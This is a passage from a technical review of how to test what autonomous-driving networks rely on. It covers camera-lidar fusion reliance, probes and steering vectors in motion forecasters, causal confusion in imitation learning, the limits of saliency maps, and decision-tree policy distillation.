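A detector trained on cameras alone scored 32.6 in the same study, so the images still contained plenty of information. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) reports a camera-only score of 35.6 for BEVFusion, whereas Essl and colleagues measured 1.1. These results probably don't conflict, because the higher score presumably comes from a version trained without lidar and so reflects how much information the images contain. The lower score measures how well the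 fusion network performs when it has only the images.

Part of the collapse is due to the design of the detectors. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, point out that TransFusion, one of the seven, detects objects from lidar first and adds camera data afterwards, so it cannot work without lidar. In BEVFusion, the later layers receive zeros where they have always had lidar features, and such unfamiliar inputs are also a problem in deletion tests. A detector can therefore score zero without lidar even if it used the cameras while the lidar worked.

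Kumar and colleagues tested milder damage by blurring parts of the camera images with patterns of dirt from real lenses, which cut the fused detector's score from 68.5 to 65.7. Deleting 90% of the lidar points at random cut it to 50.1. Adding cameras to intact lidar raised the score by about 4, but adding them to lidar with only a tenth of its points left raised it by 16. The cameras' contribution depends on the state of the lidar, so a single figure for reliance applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

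When radar replaces lidar, the camera becomes the dominant sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred the front camera's images and, in a separate test, removed radar points. For CRN, a detector that uses radar to help place image features on the grid, strong blur cut average precision from 47.3 to 35.3, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it only from 57.5 to 55.9. The scores before damage differ between the two tests, so only the drops are comparable, and even that comparison is between arbitrary amounts of damage. Zhou and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that such detectors commonly propose objects from the images and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, so much of the radar data has little chance to affect the result.

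Averages over a whole dataset also hide differences between objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They report that 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Objects that only the camera detector found were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where a small object has few lidar points but still fills enough pixels to be detected. These results describe the information in each sensor's data, as measured by two particular detectors, so a fusion network could still miss a cone that is obvious in the image.

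### What training with missing sensors changes

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which switches off a random sensor during part of training. Zhang, Wang and Zuo applied it to BEVFusion, training with both sensors half the time and each one alone a quarter of the time. The score with cameras alone rose from 0 to 12.1, but the score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and even with lidar alone it fell from 56.2 to 44.1.

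The paper's own design, Grace-BEV, did much better. It adds a camera path that doesn't need lidar. This path is trained first, then the layers that combine the sensors, and finally the whole network. Grace-BEV scored 68.3 with both sensors, 63.6 without cameras and 32.8 without lidar. The camera-only detector scored 32.6, so the fusion network had learned to use images alone about as well as a detector built only for them. The same design trained in one go scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

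Essl and colleagues froze the parts of BEVFusion that process each sensor and retrained only the layers after them. This raised the camera-only score from 1.1 to 20.0. The camera features must therefore have already contained useful information that the original later layers could not use when the camera was the only input.

Dropout makes a network less dependent on its main sensor, but it doesn't make the network rely on all its sensors equally. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that was trained with a dropout probability of 15% and kept 85% of its average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar. Some difference would probably remain after any training, because distance is much harder to measure from images than from lidar.

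### Do attention weights and gates show reliance?

Many fusion layers compute a weight for each sensor, either as attention or as a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the sensor's features. If these weights measured how much the network relied on each sensor, engineers could read them while the car drives, without removing any sensor's input.

There is a reasonable case for reading gate and attention weights as a sign of which sensor the decision rested on. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) notes that a gate of zero shuts out a failed sensor completely. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), the attention on a damaged sensor fell steadily as the damage increased, and the intact sensor's share grew. The attention also affected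 the output. With both sensors about half corrupted, the driving network's error was roughly 0.3 metres with attention and 1.3 metres with it switched off.

But a weight that changes in response to damage is not necessarily a measure of how much the output depends on the sensor. The weight's effect also depends on how large the features are and what later layers do with them. A weight of 0.9 on features close to zero may matter less than a weight of 0.1 on large ones. The network may also have combined data from the sensors before it applies the weights, for example when it uses lidar to help project the camera image onto the grid.

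Grace-BEV's gate weights would mislead a reader who took them as a measure of how much the model relies on lidar. The gate mixes two versions of the camera features, one projected with the help of lidar and one without. The lidar-guided version gets an average weight of 0.81 on intact data and still gets about 0.49 when there is no lidar. But that version is useless without lidar, since forcing its weight to 1 gave a score of 0.0 and forcing it to 0 gave 31.6. Zhang, Wang and Zuo say that the gate is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. Lidar features also reach the output by another route, which this gate doesn't control.

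It is hard to see why a weight fixed at 0.5 scored only 24.1 without lidar when the learned weight, which averaged almost the same, scored 32.8. The gate depends only on lidar features, so without them it should hardly vary between scenes. Until someone explains this, the exact scores deserve some caution, but the gap between 0.0 and 31.6 is large enough to support the conclusion.

As with attention in π0.5, a fusion weight is a sensible first guess at how much the network relies on a sensor, but researchers have to test that guess by changing the weight or the sensor's data. They don't need this test when a gate is exactly zero and the sensor has no other path into the network.

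Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, offer an alternative that follows each sensor's contribution through the whole network. They first run the network normally and record how much each activation function scaled its input. For the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones, this factor is 1 or 0. They also record the scaling in the normalisation layers. With all these factors frozen, the network is linear, and its output splits exactly into a camera part, a radar part and a remainder:

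$$F(x_c, x_r) = h_c + h_r + h_b$$

To test the split, they replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The new radar part had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original, while the camera part had a correlation of 1.00. The camera result was guaranteed, because the frozen network computes that part without any radar input.

The frozen factors come from a run with both sensors. Radar may have affected which neurons passed on the camera's signal, so the camera part shows how the network assembled its output in this scene, but not what it would detect if the radar failed. The remainder alone also produces some detections, partly because it contains interactions between the sensors. In networks with attention, features from different sensors multiply one another, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fully assign these products to either sensor.

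### When both sensors fail together

Most of these tests disturb one sensor and leave the other intact, but fog affects cameras and lidar at the same time. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a system designed to need all its sensors probably can't cope when one fails, whereas two independent subsystems would both have to fail at once. The value of the second subsystem depends heavily on how independent it is from the first.

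Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If fog then hides one pedestrian in ten thousand from both, each system's miss rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but the rate of joint misses rises about a hundredfold, which nobody could detect from the two separate miss rates.

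Even on ordinary data, the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues ran missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%, so with independent errors both would have missed 21.3%. In fact, both missed 31.2%. Distance explains part of the excess, because far objects are hard for both detectors, but even within 10 metres both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected from independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) had already reported preliminary evidence, from experiments with digits seen from different directions, that separate data sources do not guarantee independent errors.

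Researchers have gradually extended their benchmarks to failures that affect more than one sensor. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covered damage to particular sensors and complete sensor loss. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five camera-lidar detectors on ten kinds of corruption, including misalignment between the sensors. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) then combined faults in both sensors. Missing camera views or incomplete lidar echoes alone had little effect on six detectors, but the two together substantially weakened them. In simulated fog, the detectors' performance held up at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but fell sharply at 50 metres. Is-Fusion, the detector with the best score on intact data, was not the most robust.

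A fallback path helps little if the weather that disrupts the main sensor also affects the fallback sensor. Grace-BEV recovered 32.8 points when only the lidar was missing. In the most severe simulated snow, which disturbed both the images and the lidar data, it scored only 2.5, compared with 0.5 for BEVFusion.

Calibration between two sensors can fail without damaging the data from either one. To combine camera and lidar data, the software needs to know the sensors' relative position and angle. If that angle is off by two degrees, the software places the camera's evidence for a car 50 metres away about 1.7 metres to the side, nearly the width of the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each sensor then still appears to work normally, and that adaptive weighting cannot correct the offset.

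Essl and colleagues measured the effect of misalignment using the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and size. At the strongest misalignment they tried, SB-BEVFusion's score fell from 0.697 to 0.441. With the camera removed, it scored 0.696. If the lidar data still agreed with the labels, the detector would have done far better without the camera, even though the camera was working perfectly. Adding radar could help in fog, but radar points also need calibration to land in the right grid cell.

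## Motion forecasting: what a network encodes and what it uses

Once a car has detected the road users around it, a forecaster usually predicts several possible paths for each one, because a driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight. A common measure of error is minADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted one. A low error doesn't show how the forecaster produced its paths. The forecaster may have learned that a cyclist will make the car behind her slow down, or it may just have extended each road user's past path along its lane.

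Probes can show which of these a forecaster's activations contain, but researchers have to change the input or the activations to learn what the predicted path depends on.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe takes the activation $h$ of one layer and estimates the probability of each class $k$:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}$$

The classes might be "about to cross" and "waiting". Researchers leave the network unchanged, fit only the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ to labelled examples, and measure accuracy on new ones. Each $w_k$ is a direction, and the further $h$ lies along it, the more probable the class. Probes are usually linear because a more powerful probe could compute the class itself, even if the layer held only the information needed to do so.

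High probe accuracy means little without controls. If 90% of the pedestrians near a road are waiting, a probe that always predicts "waiting" is 90% accurate. The input to a forecaster also already contains much of what researchers look for, so in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained a second probe on the raw input and compared the two. Another control is to train the probe on random labels. If it learns those almost as well, its accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility more than the layer's contents.

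Probing on driving data needs one more precaution, because frames from the same drive look alike and a probe can score well by recognising the drive. In *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), Motzkus and Bernhard tested their probes on entire drives left out of training, and lowered a probe's score if it could tell which scenario a frame came from.

### When erasing a direction changes nothing

Suppose a probe reads "pedestrian about to cross" from a planner's activations with 95% accuracy, far above every control. To test whether the plan depends on this, researchers remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$ and run the remaining layers:

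$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

The planned path stays the same, so in these scenes the plan did not depend on that part of the activation at that layer. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the planner brakes for pedestrians.

The planner may still use the pedestrian's intention even if erasing the probe's direction leaves the plan unchanged. The layer may hold the information twice. For example, one number in $h$ might track the intention cleanly and another with some noise, while the later layers use only the noisy one. The probe will rely mostly on the clean number, so erasing its direction leaves the noisy one almost intact. A fresh probe trained on the erased activations would still succeed, which would reveal the second copy. The information may also reach the plan by a route that bypasses this layer. Or the scenes may be a poor test, for example if the car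 was already stopping at a red light.

Deleting the pedestrian from the input helps distinguish these cases. If the plan changes, the planner was using information about her, but not through the erased direction. If the plan stays the same even in scenes where a careful driver would brake, the planner does not use that information in those scenes, however accurately the probe can detect her.

If erasing a direction changes the plan, researchers should check why. Erasing any direction disturbs the network somewhat, so they should compare the effect with that of erasing random directions. The erased direction may also encode something else, such as the car's own speed, and losing that information could have changed the plan.

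### Reading and changing a forecaster's activations

In *Words in Motion* (2024), Taş and Wagner both probed and altered the activations of three motion forecasting transformers, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They first sorted continuous motion into classes that people can name. A track is straight if its heading changes by less than 15 degrees in total. Otherwise it is left or right, and stationary road users have their own class. Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h and high above that, and reversing is a separate class. For acceleration, they divided the distance a road user covered by the distance it would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 counts as decelerating and one above 1.1 as accelerating. Finally, they classified road users by type.

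The probes classified all four features accurately. For RedMotion on Waymo's data, the speed probe was 94.5% accurate, compared with about 62% for always answering "low". Accuracy was similar after each of the three modules that encode a road user's past motion. But the classes describe that past motion, and the forecaster receives past positions and speeds as input. Without a control probe trained on the raw input, these results show that the network keeps the information in a form that a linear model can read, but not that it has computed anything new.

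Next came the steering. Taş and Wagner collected activations for opposing classes, such as low and high speed, and subtracted one set from the other. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction, the control vector $v$. While the forecaster runs, a program adds a scaled copy of this vector to the encoding of every past time step $i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \tau v$$

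They also refined the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, taking differences between its sparse codes and decoding the result back into an activation. With the refined speed vector, setting $\tau$ to −50 lowered the predicted speed by roughly 50%, and the effect was almost proportional to $\tau$ for speed changes within ±50%. The altered forecasts still fitted the road. In one scene, raising the speed of a car about to turn right also switched its predicted route to another that followed the lanes.

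The autoencoder improved the fit to a straight line ($R^2$) from 0.969 to 0.984, but this measure also depends on the scale of $\tau$. A vector from a different type of autoencoder produced the straightest response of all, yet its $R^2$ was −0.057 because it needed values of $\tau$ about a hundred times smaller. The correlation between $\tau$ and the change in speed doesn't depend on scale, and by that measure the plain vector was nearly as good, at 0.988 compared with 0.993 for the autoencoder.

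As a practical test, Taş and Wagner altered Waymo's recordings so that road users moved at about half their real speed after the moment of prediction. RedMotion, trained on normal traffic, had a minADE of 3.27 metres on this data. Adding the speed vector reduced the error to 1.69 metres with $\tau$ at −30, 1.17 at −50 and 1.81 at −70. The error was lowest at −50, the value that should halve the speed, so the scale was about right.

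This is evidence that the speed direction affects the forecast. The effect is less surprising than it may sound, because the vector changes the encoding of the past, in effect giving the car a slower history. Even a forecaster that only extended past tracks would then predict slower motion.

The experiments also show that an accurate probe does not guarantee precise control, though Taş and Wagner may be right to conclude that precise control requires one. A vector taken after the first module steered less evenly than one taken after the third, with a correlation of 0.959 instead of 0.993, although the probes were about equally accurate at both places. For a RedMotion model trained on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the speed probe was 75.3% accurate, but the speed vector could slow the forecast by at most 3%.

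The four features are also less separate than they appear from the probes. The plain vectors for speed, acceleration and type of road user all lie within 12 degrees of one another. The pedestrian-to-vehicle vector is only 6.8 degrees from the decelerating-to-accelerating vector, presumably because vehicles move faster than people on foot. Erasing the direction for road-user type would therefore also erase nearly all of the acceleration direction. The left-to-right vector is about 123 degrees from the speed vector, whereas fully independent directions would be 90 degrees apart, so steering the model toward the right also steers it toward lower speed. This might be why, in one example, strong steering to the right brought a left-turning car to a standstill, though Taş and Wagner suspect instead that the vector cancelled out the turn.

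### Do forecasters use other road users?

A forecaster could pass all of these tests while treating every car as if it were alone on the road. In *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested for this by calculating Shapley values for the forecaster's error instead of its output. A road user scores highly if including it makes the forecast more accurate. The forecasters represented a scene as a graph, so the researchers could leave out a neighbour just by cutting its link to the road user whose path was being predicted. They left out that road user's own past by replacing it with a motionless track.

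Most neighbours are irrelevant at any given moment, and averaging over all of them would hide the few that matter. Makansi and colleagues therefore took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours $j$ in each scene and averaged these values over all scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\,\phi(x_j)\Big]$$

On two datasets of mostly pedestrians and on nuScenes, this score was close to zero. A random neighbour copied in from elsewhere contributed about as much as the real ones. Removing all neighbours from the input to Trajectron++, a leading forecaster at the time, left its average error on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49. On recordings of professional basketball, the same design did use other players, and removing them raised its error from 4.86 to 6.62. The design could therefore learn interactions, but the street data did little to train it to do so. Interactions in traffic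 are also rare and brief, so an average near zero may hide a few scenes in which a neighbour mattered a great deal.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people which road users had influenced the driver of the recording car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any one of them chose it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average. The researchers then deleted all the others. Because the deleted road users had not affected the driver, the driver's true path stayed the same, and a sound forecast should have too.

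In most scenes, the forecast barely changed, but in a minority it changed by more than a metre. The average change in minADE was 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. In one scene, the forecaster no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. These percentages count both improvements and deteriorations, so they measure sensitivity rather than loss of accuracy. Many forecasts improved when the relevant road users were removed.

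Makansi and colleagues found that neighbours hardly improve the accuracy of forecasts, while Roelofs and colleagues found that even irrelevant neighbours change them. The studies used different models and data, but both findings could hold for the same forecaster. It can depend on other road users without becoming more accurate, for instance if it has learned to treat a row of parked cars as a sign that the road goes straight. As in other deletion tests, some of the changes may also have come from unfamiliar inputs, because removing road users can leave a scene nearly empty. Training on scenes with irrelevant road users removed made the forecasters more robust, which would help whether the changes came from learned associations or unfamiliar inputs.

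### What later models do

Jeon and colleagues tested a more recent forecaster, SMART, and two small driving policies, one trained to imitate recorded drivers and one trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Their probes predicted which of 64 cells in a grid around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Because vehicles occupy some cells much more often than others, the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which gives every cell equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

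For the imitation policy, the score stayed below 0.10. With 10,000 training scenes, its activations beat the raw input by 0.07 at one second and by 0.02 at four seconds. Probes for the policy's own future position scored above 0.5. The reinforcement-learning policy reached its goal in 98.9% of unseen scenes, yet at four seconds its activations were slightly worse than the raw input for predicting other vehicles. Perhaps these scenes, which had no traffic lights, require little long-range prediction, or the policy encodes its predictions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

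More worryingly, in the imitation policy, the probe's signal for the area around the car became clearly stronger only in the last second before a collision, which is too late to avoid it. The other policy showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was less data.

When Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from the simulation, both policies left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. Performance fell less for policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues interpret the decline as a spurious reliance on the presence of other vehicles, and an empty road was probably also unlike the policies' training data. As in the 2022 benchmark, other vehicles affected the output in ways that had little to do with avoiding them.

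To test whether predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, they altered the predictions inside the network. The activation $g_o$ of another vehicle $o$ sits in an early layer. They added to it the probe directions $w_l^{s}$ for a chosen future position $l$, averaged over the set $S$ of prediction times and scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$g_o' = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^{s}$$

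A second probe then read the car's own plan from a later layer. In most cases, the researchers moved the other vehicle into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In the rest, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve. The plan responded as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. The imitation policy changed its route as intended in 20 of 23 cases, but sped up when it should have in only 4 of 15.

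This is better evidence of use than any probe accuracy, but the second probe shows only what the later layer encodes about the plan. Nobody let the altered policies drive to see whether the car would follow that plan. Jeon and colleagues also show some examples in which they inserted a random position instead. The plan hardly changed in several of these, but in one it became a zigzag. Without a success rate for random positions, it is hard to know how much of the effect is due to the content of the prediction.

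### Inside end-to-end planners

Few researchers have looked inside end-to-end planners. Two papers that did so in 2026 each describe their approach as a first.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a planner that uses a single front camera. The planner gathers all the information it needs in one activation. This activation starts as an encoding of the car's recent motion and its route instruction (left, right or straight), then picks up information from the image. Groups of features that tended to be active together predicted the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, even though the researchers did not use the instruction to form the groups. But the instruction is an input, so this result has the same problem as the one for past speed in *Words in Motion*.

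In a more informative test, they ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and the image in combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. About two thirds of the variation did not depend on the image.

They then used an image-editing model to add pedestrians or stop signs to the camera images, or to turn green lights red, and recorded which features responded. They also amplified the most responsive features one at a time and measured whether the planner braked harder. If the planner used these features to decide when to stop, the two effects should match closely. The effects matched in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.172, so one effect explains about 3% of the variation in the other.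 As in the pedestrian example, many features that respond to a pedestrian do little to make the car brake, at least when amplified individually. Some features did control braking reliably, and amplifying the best of them increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. All of these tests were open-loop.

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, that propose many paths and choose the one with the best score. They placed a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage and found that the most active features were often not the ones that influenced the choice. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight path that the planner chose.

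GTRS gives each path separate scores for things like collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights, so researchers can trace which scores a feature affects. Using a form of activation patching, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each score changed. A feature for a car close ahead affected the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at red lights, which may explain the association, but a planner that relies on it could score paths wrongly at a red light with no queue. A probe for "car ahead" would have found this feature but not its effect on the traffic-light score.

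Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to worsen several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the original planner's 0.524 without the autoencoder. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and avoiding collisions, while the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner had become more cautious. The traffic-light score barely changed. The change in driving shows that the planner used the three features, but they were chosen for their effects and the study did not establish what they represent, so it is unknown what the planner used them for.

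## Control policies: causal confusion and networks built to be read

The planner whose traffic-light score depended on a car close ahead may have learned a correlation instead of a cause. Policies that learn by imitation are especially prone to this error, called causal confusion. A causally confused policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them, and it fails once its own actions determine what happens next.

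### A brake light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Braking lasts many frames, and the light is on in almost all of them, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second network drives better despite receiving less information, because it has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian.

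Tests on recordings cannot reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too. The problem is the difference between observing that a light is on and switching it on:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = p(\text{brake})$$

The first probability describes the recordings. The second is how often drivers would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. The light doesn't influence them, so this equals their usual rate of braking. Imitation learning fits the first probability, but a policy needs the second to control the vehicle.

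De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration. In their experiments, they took two simple control tasks and three Atari games and added the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, the action appeared as a small digit on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the digit predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

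They also cite an earlier result from a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. Because drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, a policy that can infer the last action learns to repeat it.

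De Haan and colleagues propose identifying the true causes by experiment. If the input consists of $n$ separate factors, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained one network with random factors hidden, so that it could act on any of these sets, and then let it act on different sets to find out which factors earned reward. In the two control tasks, tens of attempts were enough to identify the true causes. But the method requires letting the wrong policies act, which is hardly possible on a public road. The factors must also be separate. When the researchers mixed them mathematically, the reward in one task fell from −137 to −145, and in a version that questioned the expert instead, it fell from −140 to −165.

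### Larger datasets have not removed the problem

More data helps only if it includes cases in which the misleading correlation does not hold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with a horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, even if this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired the white background with the horizontal pull. After the researchers rebalanced the dataset, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts. A rival method, which compared failed and successful attempts, apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present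 but was not the cause.

Large pretrained models have the same weakness. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a fast-food packing task in which every demonstration began with two burgers and the operator packed one first. The models learned to pack the fries when one burger remained in view, and did not keep track of what they had already packed. In an example from *CofactVLA* (2026), π0.5 completed a task on the usual background but failed on a checkered one.

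In driving, the most likely shortcut is the car's own motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a planner can score competitively using only this motion and the route instruction, and calls shortcut learning an open challenge. This fits the earlier finding that one planner's features depended mostly on inputs other than the camera image. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies, such as randomly hiding past motion during training or adding closed-loop reinforcement learning. De Haan and colleagues tested a version of hiding past motion and found that it helped, but less than their own method.

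Developers can therefore reduce causal confusion, but many of the remedies work best when someone already knows which correlation to break, and interpretability methods can be used to look for it.

### Why saliency maps mislead for policies

An attribution map over an image, usually called a saliency map, is the obvious tool for checking whether a policy relies on a brake light. General tests of attribution measure whether the map highlights the pixels that affected one output, but people who study policies usually want to explain a behaviour, such as aiming or avoiding, that extends over many frames.

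In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Forty of these claims gave a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce an image the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game, using versions of Atari games in which they could move any object, so the altered images were still valid. They then checked whether the saliency map changed as the proposed explanation implied.

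Atrey and colleagues found evidence against a popular account of agents trained on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The account holds that agents dig a tunnel through the wall and then aim for it. Saliency maps did highlight the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the highlight faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general should have produced about the same highlight in each position.

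Saliency maps of an agent trained to play Amidar, a maze game, highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned different rewards under each change, typically because it died early, while the highlight on the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlight was 0.04 to 0.27. They also tested whether the agent attends more to enemies that come close. Moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on the enemy's highlight, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

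These results cast more doubt on the explanations people drew from the saliency maps than on the maps themselves. The agent may have learned to respond to tunnels only where they usually appeared, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The displayed score did affect play, as its highlight suggested, but the map did not show what the agent used the score for or how badly it would play if the score were wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

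Newer work mostly accepts this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends saliency maps, but only when researchers compare them systematically across reward functions, learning algorithms and environments, and link them to experiments on behaviour. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that explanation methods still lack tests against a known mechanism, and offers a fully understood simulation of the Atari console for such tests. A method that passes them could still fail on a trained policy, whose mechanism nobody knows in advance.

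### Distilling a network into a decision tree

The alternative is to use a policy that people or programs can analyse directly. A decision tree is a series of questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", and each path through the questions ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, first train a neural network and then have a tree imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

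1. The network plays the task, and the program records each state $s$ with the action the network chose.
2. The program draws a training set from these records, choosing states more often the more a mistake there would cost.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The tree plays the task. The program records the states it reaches, labels each one with the action the network would have chosen, and adds them to the records.
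5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps the best tree.

The fourth step exposes the tree to the consequences of its own errors, which ordinary imitation never does. It comes from an older algorithm called DAgger. The weighting in the second step is new:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward the network would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first took action $a$. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a cart, with one point for every step the pole stays up. While the pole is upright, a wrong push loses almost no points, because the next push can correct it. If the pole is about to fall with 150 steps left, a wrong push can lose 150 points, so the tree's training set will contain many such states. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967.

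A tree makes proofs feasible because it divides the possible states into regions and applies one simple rule in each. In a simplified Pong with a single paddle, where the ball moves in straight lines, the entire game can be written as a set of linear inequalities. A solver can then search for any starting state from which the paddle misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. After they added one rule to the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

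Their other proofs are narrower. For the cart and pole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. For the full Atari Pong, they had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could only calculate how far a given state could change before the tree chose a different action. The calculation took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same five states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

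These proofs apply to the tree and not to the network it imitates, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree. The original network did not have the failure at the edge of the screen, but it might have others that nobody has found.

The trees performed almost as well as the networks in these tasks. They matched the networks' perfect scores in Pong and cart-pole, and for a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the tree earned a reward of 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, about 4% less. But that tree had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the calculations in trees this deep, even though a program can always list the rules behind a decision. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are larger than they need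 to be for their performance. Bastani and colleagues were aiming for verification rather than readability, and the half-cheetah tree shows that these goals can differ greatly.

### Nineteen neurons behind a camera network

Neural circuit policies keep the neural network but make it small enough to examine cell by cell. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built one that steers a car along its lane with 19 control neurons and 253 connections, a design inspired by the nervous system of a worm. Each neuron's activity $x$ changes over time according to an equation of this form:

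$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\Big[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\Big]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

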